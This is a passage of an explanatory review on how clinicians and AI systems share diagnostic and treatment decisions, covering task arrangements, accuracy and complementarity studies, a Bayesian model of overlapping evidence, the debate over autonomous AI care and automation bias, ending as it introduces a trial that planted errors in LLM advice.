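# Sharing clinical judgement between clinicians and AI systems: failure modes, task handover and risk management

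## What changes when a clinical judgement is shared with an AI system?

Clinical judgement is the reasoning by which doctors, nurses and other clinicians work out what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it. AI systems now carry out parts of that reasoning. Some do one narrow job, such as marking suspicious areas on an X-ray. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language. Both can serve as clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient when they are making a decision. Clinical decision support is much older than LLMs and includes simple tools, such as an on-screen warning that a patient is allergic to penicillin.

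A clinician and an AI system that work on the same case form a pair. Several clinicians who share a patient's care, with one or more AI systems, form a clinical team. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes AI as a member of the diagnostic team alongside the patient and the clinician, whereas earlier definitions had generally included only people. This description overstates the software's role, since software cannot answer for a mistake as a colleague can, but it usefully draws attention to the team. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hospitals measure the accuracy, safety and workload of the clinician and AI system together, in the real workflow, and record how often clinicians accept, edit or override the output.

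### One patient, step by step

Suppose a 74-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. The doctor suspects pneumonia, a lung infection, and asks when the cough started, what other illnesses she has and which medicines she takes. The doctor also checks how fast she is breathing and how much oxygen is in her blood, then orders blood tests and a chest X-ray. Software can already do some of this work, by turning the conversation into a written note or summarising years of records.

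Next the doctor interprets the findings. A white patch on the X-ray may be pneumonia, fluid from a failing heart, or a tumour. Image software can mark the patch and attach a probability to it, and an LLM can list the diagnoses that fit the whole picture. The doctor then decides whether to give antibiotics, which ones, and whether the woman can go home. An LLM can recommend a plan. Someone then has to write the prescription and give the first dose. Software can draft the prescription or, where the rules permit, issue it. Over the following days, the staff check whether the treatment is working. If the fever has not settled, the diagnosis or the drug may be wrong, and the doctor goes back to an earlier step. Software can monitor the woman's readings and alert a nurse when they get worse.

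Each step depends on the ones before it, so an AI system that takes over one step also affects the others. If the transcription software leaves the penicillin allergy out of the note, a colleague who chooses the antibiotic from that note an hour later has no reason to suspect a problem, even if their own reasoning is sound. The AI system can also lack information that the clinician has. The X-ray software processes only the image, while the doctor knows that the woman has had heart failure for years and that her ankles are swollen. In a dermatology study cited by Li and colleagues, clinicians beat a leading AI system because they could use the patient's history and other cues that the system did not have.

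### Five arrangements

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes three broad ways hospitals can use an AI system in these steps: supporting a clinician who does the task, sorting or allocating cases, and drafting work for a clinician to verify. Support can mean advice or a second reading, which differ enough to treat separately. Sorting cases and deciding them also need separate treatment, which makes five arrangements.

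In the simplest arrangement, the LLM gives advice. The doctor enters the patient's symptoms and results, the LLM returns likely diagnoses or comments on the plan, and the doctor decides. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial of this arrangement, in which clinical officers (non-physician clinicians who diagnose and treat patients) at 16 Kenyan facilities used electronic records with or without help from an LLM.

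A second reader examines the same material as the clinician, so that one may catch what the other overlooked. The doctor's opinion is independent only if they read the X-ray before seeing the software's marks. Strong and colleagues cite a 2025 study at several centres in which AI support for detecting bleeding inside the skull performed best as a second reader alongside radiologists.

An AI system that sorts cases by urgency changes the order of the queue and leaves the diagnosis to people. The woman's X-ray might move to the top of the radiologist's list, which moves somebody else's down. If the system sorts wrongly, the harm falls on the patient whose X-ray was moved down. Stroke care is an established example. In a 2023 study that Strong and colleagues include, software that helped identify blocked large arteries in the brain sped up patient transfers between hospitals.

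In drafting with sign-off, the AI system writes an X-ray report, note or discharge letter, and a clinician corrects and approves it before it takes effect. Strong and colleagues describe a 2025 primary-care project that used a scribe (software that drafts consultation notes) and judged it by the documentation time it saved and by feedback on rapport with patients. The clinician's job is closer to an editor's than to a diagnostician's. The review warns that this adds hidden checking work and that the checking may become passive.

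Finally, an AI system can handle cases within set limits by itself and escalate the rest, as in Utah's 2026 programme for renewing certain prescriptions. Chest X-ray reporting could work similarly. Li and colleagues list a study of software that identifies unremarkable chest X-rays for automatic reporting, maintaining safety and saving some work. If the software found the patch on our patient's X-ray, the image would go to a radiologist, but if it missed the patch, the emergency doctor would receive a report that the X-ray was normal, without a radiologist having checked it.

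### Why accuracy alone does not settle the matter

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and those it fails to flag are missed cases. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, and those it flags are false alarms. Developers can usually raise sensitivity by setting the software to flag weaker signs, but this also produces more false alarms. In pneumonia, a missed case delays antibiotics, while a false alarm leads to unnecessary antibiotics and perhaps a delay in finding the real cause of the symptoms. False alarms can also add to the time staff spend reviewing results. Strong and colleagues cite a 2025 study of software for finding aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) as an example of frequent false alarms.

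Most of these figures come from testing the AI system by itself. For example, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared five LLMs with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases, and panels of physicians rated the answers without knowing their source. Such a study doesn't show what a clinician would do after reading the LLM's answer. The test questions may also differ from those clinicians ask at work. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, observe that developers and researchers have relied largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions, and built their own evaluation from 620 real queries submitted by physicians in 30 specialties. That makes the test more realistic, but it still doesn't show what clinicians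 would do with the answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much remains open. Of 200 patients who all have pneumonia, the AI system working alone recognises 180 (a sensitivity of 90%) and the doctor working alone recognises 160 (80%). If their mistakes are unrelated, the patients divide as follows.

| Who recognises the pneumonia when working alone | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both the doctor and the AI system | 144 |
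| Only the AI system | 36 |
| Only the doctor | 16 |
| Neither | 4 |

If the doctor has the final word and keeps every answer on which the two agree, the pair finds the 144 patients both identified, plus however many of the 52 disputed cases the doctor settles correctly. A doctor who always defers to the AI system finds 180, and one who always ignores it finds 160. The pair does better than the AI system alone only if the doctor settles more than 36 disputes correctly, and worse than the doctor alone if the doctor settles fewer than 16 correctly. The same two sensitivities are therefore compatible with the pair finding anywhere from 144 to 196 patients.

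The outcome depends on appropriate reliance, which means that the doctor follows the AI system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Without this, there can be no complementarity, where the pair performs better than either the clinician or the AI system alone. Their mistakes may also overlap. If the 20 patients whom the AI system misses are all among the 40 whom the doctor misses, the pair will find only 180 even if they resolve every disagreement correctly. A doctor who tries to avoid missed cases by treating everyone whom either of them flags takes on the false alarms of both. The table also treats the doctor's own opinion as fixed, but automation bias, the acceptance of an automated output without enough checking, can change that opinion before the doctor has properly formed it.

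An AI tool's accuracy alone doesn't show how it will affect clinicians' decisions. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya that used an LLM between July and September 2024. Judged by itself, the LLM did well. Its guidance on managing patients agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it invented content in only 3.4%. But the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. Using the tool also fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes in 118 encounters. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of encounters. The study used an older model and had no comparison group, and its results don't establish whether patients were better off.

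The 2025 trial in Kenya, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, compared outcomes for 9,691 patients whom 103 clinical officers treated with or without an LLM. Experts judged that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure with the LLM were 0.77 times those without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the data are consistent with anything from a sizeable benefit to a slight harm. The investigators concluded that the assistance was safe and that any benefit was probably modest, which even a high benchmark score would not have predicted.

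### How many clinicians use these tools

AI use among physicians has nonetheless spread quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of US physicians use at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% is less useful because it includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Physicians most often used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%). They also used it to document visits and billing codes (28%), draft replies to patients (19%) and help with diagnosis (17%).

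Later in the year, a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians found a higher total. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 89% had used AI for work in the past year, though only 20% had received any formal training in it. Among primary care doctors, 53% had used it to review test results or images. The medical association's figure was only 17%, but it counted doctors who had made assisted diagnosis part of their practice, which is a much stricter test than having used a tool to look at a result. Use was also lower in a worldwide survey by the publisher Elsevier. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that 49% of the 2,757 doctors and nurses surveyed in 118 countries used an AI tool for work, and only 37% called such tools trustworthy.

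A study in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 used logs from OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, so its findings don't depend on what people remember or who replies to a survey. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports the main result, a rise in monthly active users in the United States from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and diagnosis made up 13.9%. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that the company supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors. It also reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. It makes sense for surgeons to look up what they don't know, but they are also least equipped to check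 those answers.

### Where the evidence lies

Research on people and AI systems working together in healthcare has concentrated on diagnosis. Strong and colleagues searched for studies of such work published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 140 they included, 88 concerned diagnosis, 26 treatment, 20 screening and the sorting of cases, and 11 paperwork, with some studies counted under more than one heading. Writing and looking things up, the main uses in the medical association's survey, are therefore among the less studied, and only 26 studies concerned treatment, although clinicians send OpenEvidence millions of treatment questions. The review excluded AI systems that work without human input.

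Of the 140 studies, 121 (86%) reported a positive finding, but Strong and colleagues rightly caution against reading this as a measure of how well the arrangements work. Each study used its own measure of success, which might be accuracy, speed or whether the staff liked the tool. The reviewers did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, and they think it likely that positive findings are over-represented. Only 86 of the 140 studies compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it. In diagnosis, the best-studied area, 67 studies made this comparison, but only 36 of those also reported how the AI system performed on its own, which is needed to tell whether the clinician and AI together did better than either alone.

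Studies that measure patient outcomes are even rarer. Four of the 26 treatment studies defined success by what happened to patients in real care: one on childhood asthma, one on sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), one on imaging of the heart's arteries and one on planning brain surgery. Most evaluations in the review measured only the decision itself, such as whether the diagnosis was correct or whether it took a few minutes less. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* describes the same shortage of outcome evidence for the AI models that clinicians now consult every day, amid a dispute over whether general-purpose models outperform OpenEvidence on benchmarks. Strong and colleagues explain that better detection may not help patients if staffing, escalation and access to treatment stay the same. For example, software may find the woman's pneumonia an hour sooner, but this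 won't help her if no one is free to start the antibiotics sooner.

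## Do clinicians with AI decide better than either alone?

The question covers two claims, one with much better evidence than the other. The weaker claim, augmentation, is that a clinician decides better with an AI system than without it. The stronger claim, complementarity, is that the pair also decides better than the AI system alone. A clinic that would otherwise rely on its own staff needs only augmentation. Complementarity matters once the clinic could let the AI system decide by itself, because the clinic would then need a reason to keep a clinician on the task.

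Many of the diagnostic studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed don't report the AI system's own score, so they can test only augmentation. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) brought together seven clinical studies that recorded scores for the clinicians, the AI system and the two together. In each study, clinicians first made a diagnosis alone, then saw the AI system's answer and made a final decision. The table gives the share of correct answers.

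| Task | Clinicians alone | AI system alone | Clinicians after seeing the AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
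| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The clinicians improved with AI in all seven studies, but the pair did better than either alone only in the last three, which are also the only three in which the clinicians had initially outperformed the AI system. Where the AI system was better, the clinicians' scores rose but stayed below its score. Most of the differences are small, and the largest gain, for spinal fractures, comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Only the studies of spinal fractures and large-bowel growths used a real AI system; the others simulated one. The clinicians also looked at every case twice, which may account for some of the improvement.

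### What the reviews found

Larger collections of studies show much the same pattern. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed data from 52 clinical studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that pairs rarely achieve full complementarity, where they outperform both the clinician and the AI system alone. Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician, appears to cite the same analysis in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. He reports an average gain of seven percentage points over clinicians alone and says that fewer than half of the pairs beat both the clinician and the AI system, which is slightly more favourable than "rarely" suggests.

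In Liu and colleagues' analysis, junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, which would make sense if the AI system mostly supplied knowledge that seniors already had. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI output together than when they made their own diagnosis first. However, a clinician who sees the AI output straight away may anchor on it and never form a separate view, which is one reason to test different workflows against each other. Everett, Bunning and colleagues did this for diagnosis in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. In all seven studies in the table, clinicians answered before seeing the AI output, so the results may understate how well clinicians can do with AI.

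The evidence on LLMs is thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies published up to June 2025 that compared clinicians working with and without an LLM. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. Together they suggested that clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95% confidence interval (0.08 to 32.74) was wide enough to include both a large harm and a large benefit. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed an average gain of 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). However, the prediction interval, the range in which the result from a new setting would probably fall, ran from about 32 points worse to 41 points better, so a hospital could not count on the average gain.

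Three studies of speed showed no overall difference. LLMs improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates remained at about 26% to 36%. A hospital that judges a drafting tool by how complete or readable its notes are could miss these errors, since a well-written note can still contain the wrong drug or date. In the studies that also tested an LLM by itself, clinicians using an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone.

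This pattern predates the current models. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises their results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread and let reviewers combine studies that use different scales. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone, and the gap was largest in tasks that involved making decisions. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) adds that combining the two helped when people were better than the model and made things worse when the model was better, which matches the table above.

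The best-known medical example of AI alone outscoring clinicians who use it is the first randomised trial of GPT-4 in diagnosis (Goh et al., 2024). GPT-4 alone reached a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who used it reached 76%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, which makes the 92% outdated, but the 16-point gap is harder to dismiss because the physicians had access to the same model that outscored them.

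### Better decisions in Kenya, but no clear change in outcomes

A 2025 trial in Kenyan primary care (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) tested AI support for clinicians in ordinary practice, with GPT-4o built into the electronic record. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations. The odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the LLM as without it (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). However, treatment failures within 14 days did not fall significantly.

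There are several possible reasons. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in either group, which left little room for improvement, and the investigators had planned the trial to detect a larger effect. They estimated that finding modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The clinics already audited their care regularly and gave staff feedback, so they may have had less to gain than other clinics. The LLM may also have improved the notes more than the care. The experts judged what clinicians had written down, and the trial found no difference in several specific checks, including correct antibiotic use, unnecessary malaria treatment and the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

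The trial did not test complementarity, because no group of patients received the LLM's advice without a clinician. Such a group would be hard to set up in these clinics, because the LLM worked from what the clinical officer had typed into the record. Without the officer's questions and examination, it would have had nothing to analyse.

### Why pairs fall short

In the four studies where clinicians with AI did no better than the AI system alone, clinicians rejected correct AI answers far more often than they gave up their own correct answers for wrong ones, though much of the worry about medical AI concerns the second error. Campagner and colleagues counted how often the clinician's first answer, the AI output and the final decision were each correct. In 2,016 decisions across these studies, the clinician was wrong at first and the AI system was right. Clinicians switched to the right answer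 in 677 of them (34%) and kept their own wrong answer in the other 1,339. In another 1,188 decisions, the clinician was right at first and the AI system was wrong. Clinicians kept their own answer in 1,019 of these (86%) and gave it up in 169.

The Kenyan trial supports the same conclusion. The software showed a red alert when the LLM classed something in the clinician's record as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, including at least 634 where they had rated the advice as sound. They may not have known everything that shaped a decision, such as a test the patient couldn't afford, but this is unlikely to explain hundreds of cases.

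Campagner and colleagues offer a different explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI system discourages clinicians from correcting it. Their counts don't fit this very well, since the clinicians often overrode the AI system and were usually wrong when they did. In the knee study, for example, they overrode it correctly 202 times and mistakenly 238 times. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI system is right in a larger share of the disagreements, so a clinician who keeps overriding it at the same rate will make more mistakes, even if their own skill hasn't changed.

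The paper's formal conditions show how selective the clinician has to be. Suppose that the pair keeps every answer on which the clinician and the AI system agree. Those cases add equally to everyone's score, so only the disagreements can separate the pair from its members:

- The pair beats the AI system if the clinician's correct overrides outnumber the mistaken ones. Campagner and colleagues call this Human Correction.
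- The pair beats the clinician if the clinician accepts right answers from the AI system more often than wrong ones, in cases where the two had disagreed. They call this Algorithmic Correction.

If the pair keeps all agreed answers, it achieves complementarity if and only if it meets both conditions. When the AI system is the more accurate of the two, Human Correction is enough, because a pair that is more accurate than its better member is also more accurate than the other.

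In the earlier example of 200 patients with pneumonia, only the doctor recognises the disease in 16 and only the AI system recognises it in 36. If the doctor correctly overrides the AI system for 12 of the 16 and mistakenly overrides it for 10 of the 36, the pair finds 182 patients, compared with 180 for the AI system alone. With 14 mistaken overrides, the pair finds 178, fewer than the AI system alone.

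In practice, pairs sometimes change an answer on which both members agreed. In the spinal fracture study, the orthopaedists changed 10 such answers from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. Campagner and colleagues therefore extend the conditions so that the net gain from settling disagreements must exceed any net loss from changing agreed answers. The orthopaedists easily met the extended conditions because, when they disagreed with the AI, they overrode it correctly 45 times and mistakenly 9 times, and accepted its answer correctly 38 times and mistakenly 5 times.

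A pair can also achieve complementarity when the clinicians' reliance on the AI system is rather poor. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians who were wrong at first rejected the AI system's correct answer 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. The pair still beat both members because the clinicians started out more accurate than the AI system and correctly overrode it 494 times. However, the pair beat the clinicians alone by only about one and a half percentage points, and could have been considerably more accurate if the clinicians had accepted more of the AI system's correct answers.

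To do better, clinicians need to know when their own judgement is likely to be wrong. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity and can measure it by checking whether people are more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. A doctor who is equally confident when right and when wrong has no good basis for deciding when to accept the AI's answer if they disagree. Campagner and colleagues suggest that software should show how reliable its answer is in each case. They are more wary of explanations, which can persuade a clinician to accept a wrong answer.

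### What a second opinion adds in screening

A screening programme can avoid the problem of overrides by using a fixed rule. Suppose 10,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have the disease. The clinician misses 20 cases and the AI system misses 10. Each also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495 false alarms. The programme could recall everyone either of them flags, or only the people both flag.

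| Who is recalled | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the clinician flags | 80 | 20 | 495 |
| Those the AI system flags | 90 | 10 | 495 |
| Those either flags, with independent errors | 98 | 2 | about 965 |
| Those either flags, if the clinician misses half of the AI system's misses | 95 | 5 | about 965 |
| Those both flag, with independent errors | 72 | 28 | about 25 |

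If the errors are independent, the clinician misses 20% of the 10 cases that the AI system missed, which leaves two undetected. False alarms nearly double, because the clinician and the AI system each flag 495 healthy people, and only about 25 people are in both groups. Compared with the AI system alone, the programme finds eight more cases and recalls about 470 more healthy people, or about 59 for each extra case.

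Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a small or faint tumour is hard for anyone to see. If the clinician also misses half of the cases the AI system misses, the programme finds only five more cases than the AI system alone. With the same number of false alarms, that is 94 false alarms for each extra case. The clinician and the AI system might also share some false alarms, which would reduce the total. A programme therefore needs to know how often the two miss the same cases and raise the same false alarms.

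Whether this pair achieves complementarity also depends on what one counts. Recalling everyone whom either flags finds the most disease but produces 967 errors, against 505 for the AI system alone. Requiring both to flag a person produces only about 53 errors but leaves 28 of the 100 people with the disease untreated. Healthy people outnumber the sick by 99 to 1 here, so a simple count of errors mostly measures false alarms.

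### When both rely on the same evidence

The value of a second opinion thus depends on what it adds to the first. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They separate the value of an AI system's information by itself from its marginal value, the improvement it could bring to someone who already has the clinician's information.

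Adding a second assessment can be very valuable. In a hypothetical example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a clinician and an AI system, using different evidence, each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is about 6.5%, which is probably too low to justify treatment. If both assess the patient and both flag it, the probability is about 83%, which may be high enough. A second assessment can also add almost nothing, as when software and an expert radiologist extract the same information from the same X-ray.

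Clinicians may not use the information well, however, and Amin and colleagues show that the two effects simply subtract:

*Improvement over the clinician alone = marginal value of the AI system's information − loss from using it badly*

An AI system can make an imperfect clinician's decisions worse, though it could never do so for a clinician who combined all the information perfectly, since that clinician could ignore anything of no value. Amin and colleagues focus on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a doctor sees a white patch on an X-ray and leans towards pneumonia, and the software processes the same patch and also outputs pneumonia. The doctor becomes much more confident, even though both opinions rest on the same patch.

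To measure this, the model treats each opinion as an average of many small clues. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI system's clues that the clinician already has. Each opinion also has a precision, which is higher when its errors vary less. Let *p* stand for the precision of what everyone knows before seeing the patient, *c* for that of the clinician's information and *a* for that of the AI system's. If *T* = *p* + *c* + *a*, the expected squared error of a clinician who neglects the overlap is

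1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

against 1/(*p* + *c*) for the clinician alone and 1/(*p* + *a*) for the AI system alone. The first term is the error that the clinician would make if the opinions really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero.

The AI system therefore improves the clinician's decisions only if *a* is greater than (*p* + *c*)(2λ − 1). When the clinician already has less than half of the AI system's information, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak AI system helps. When the clinician has more than half, a weak AI system does harm because the clinician counts the shared evidence twice and gains little new information. The table gives results for *p* = *c* = 1, the values Amin and colleagues use in their illustrations, with the AI system's precision shown as a multiple of the clinician's.

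| Overlap (λ) | Clinician alone is best | Pair is best | AI system alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

Amin and colleagues call these three outcomes impairment, complementarity and automation. Augmentation means that the pair beats the clinician alone, even if the AI system would do better still by itself. At an overlap of 67%, the pair is the best choice only if the AI system is roughly as good as the clinician, and at 85% it never is. The same reasoning helps explain why senior clinicians gain less, since a given AI system adds less the more a clinician already knows.

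In this model, the AI system alone always ends up outperforming the clinician-AI pair if AI systems keep improving and clinicians keep making the same mistake. The result depends heavily on that mistake. If clinicians combined the information perfectly, the pair would do at least as well as the AI system, however precise it became. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training clinicians to recognise overlap, and training AI systems to predict what clinicians miss instead of what they already know. Software that searches ten years of records for a forgotten drug reaction may add more than a slightly better reading of the X-ray in front of the doctor.

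The model contains no clinical data, and nobody has yet measured the overlap across real medical tasks. The model assumes that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI systems improve, which may not hold if the systems gain access to new kinds of information, such as readings from wearable sensors. It also covers only correlation neglect, in which a doctor gives the AI system's opinion too much weight, whereas many of the clinicians in the seven studies gave it too little. The subtraction above applies to both mistakes, but the thresholds in the table apply only to correlation neglect.

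### The argument for AI alone

If clinicians tend to worsen the decisions of an AI system that outperforms them, one might conclude that they should leave some decisions to it. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA*. They reject the view of the main US physicians' associations that AI should only support doctors, and the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that AI-aided doctors will provide the best care available, with AI-only care as medicine's "economy class".

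Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI systems alone already match or exceed physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. According to epocrates' summary of the evidence, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system chose appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%. Emanuel and colleagues also argue that when an AI system is consistently better than people, adding a person makes its results worse. They base this on the review of 106 experiments and on the gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it. They conclude that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some real clinical work by 2030. They make an exception for radiology,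 where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

The four failed pairs in the first table reasonably support the claim that people have so far worsened the performance of better AI systems, but better training or a different workflow could change that. The evidence that AI systems are already better is weaker than the percentages suggest, because nearly all of it comes from written cases and simulations. Whoever writes such a case has already asked the questions, examined the patient and decided which facts to include. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine or describe chest pain as indigestion, and the exchange of information between a user and an LLM is a known point of failure. More recent results have the same limitation. In a 2026 study that Gupta describes in Hindustan Times, an autonomous system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for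 physicians, but the patient records were simulated.

Emanuel and colleagues are also selective about which evidence from old models they accept. They set aside a review of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is fair, but they also rely on an old model, GPT-4, to show that physicians make AI worse. Newer models strengthen the prediction that AI alone will improve, but don't settle whether physicians who use them will still do worse than AI alone.

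Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist (Advisory Board, 2026) with a stake in both Curai Health and OpenAI (epocrates). This is a good reason to check which studies they left out, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The American Medical Association has an obvious interest on the other side. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay involved at present, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. That doubt concerns what patients will accept and does not settle the dispute over accuracy. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians*, offers a more useful reply from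 the history of quality improvement in hospitals. He starts from health researcher Avedis Donabedian's traditional framework, which distinguishes the structure of care, the process and the outcome for patients. The distinction matters here because the LLM in the Kenyan trial improved the process but had no clear effect on the outcome.

Clinicians and AI can also be combined without giving a doctor the final word. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) combined the diagnoses of physicians and LLMs on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups outperformed individual physicians, single LLMs, and groups made up only of physicians or only of LLMs. Physicians therefore improved the combined diagnosis even where LLMs did well, at least when they did not have to judge the LLM's answer. These were again written cases, and asking several physicians about every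 patient would be expensive. Another option is deferral, in which the AI system decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician.

### Is complementarity the right test?

Everyone in this dispute judges an arrangement mainly by its accuracy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that complementarity is a poor standard by itself. It only requires the pair to do better than either member alone, so an inaccurate pair can meet it. If a clinician is right 40% of the time and an AI system 45%, a pair that is right 50% of the time achieves complementarity but is still wrong about half of patients.

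An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose that a pair's accuracy rises by three percentage points for 900 patients and falls by ten points for another 100. The pair gets 17 more cases right overall, so it would appear successful in a study that reports only the total. Complementarity also doesn't measure the size of the gain or the effort needed to achieve it. A pair that beats the AI system by half a percentage point meets the criterion even if the clinician needs twice as long for each case, which leaves less time for other patients.

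Researchers can establish complementarity only after they know the right answers, which is too late to help a doctor decide whether to trust the AI system today. A past result may also stop applying when a developer updates the software or clinicians change how they use it. Ferrario and colleagues therefore propose treating complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as stability after updates and staff competence. They also want researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", where the gain justifies the extra effort.

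Using an AI system alongside a clinician can be worthwhile even if the two together do no better than the AI would alone, provided the AI could not realistically do the job alone. In the Kenyan clinics, the LLM cost about four US cents per patient, and average spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower for patients whose clinicians used it. The clinics could not replace the clinical officers with the LLM, so the useful comparison for them was between officers with it and officers without it.

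## Why do clinicians and AI systems repeat each other's errors?

In the screening example, the clinician and the AI system examined each case separately, even if they sometimes missed the same patients. In ordinary work, one of them often sees the other's answer first. A doctor who reads "heart failure" in the software's output may look less carefully for pneumonia. An LLM that receives a note mentioning suspected pneumonia may return pneumonia as its own leading diagnosis. Their agreement then provides very little evidence that the diagnosis is correct, because one opinion has shaped the other.

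Clinicians repeat AI systems' errors because of automation bias, which takes two forms. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice, for example by treating a patient for heart failure because the software misread the X-ray. In an omission error, the clinician misses something because the software did not flag it. A doctor who expects the software to mark every suspicious area may assume an unmarked X-ray is normal and barely look at it.

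Clinicians also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because they stay too close to their own first answer. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call this self-anchoring bias in *Calibrating Reliance*. The same clinician can make both mistakes, so a hospital can't solve the problem by telling its staff to trust the software either more or less. Clinicians need a way to tell good advice from bad, because trusting the software more would lead them to accept more of both.

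### Following wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues tested commission errors in a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the investigators planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

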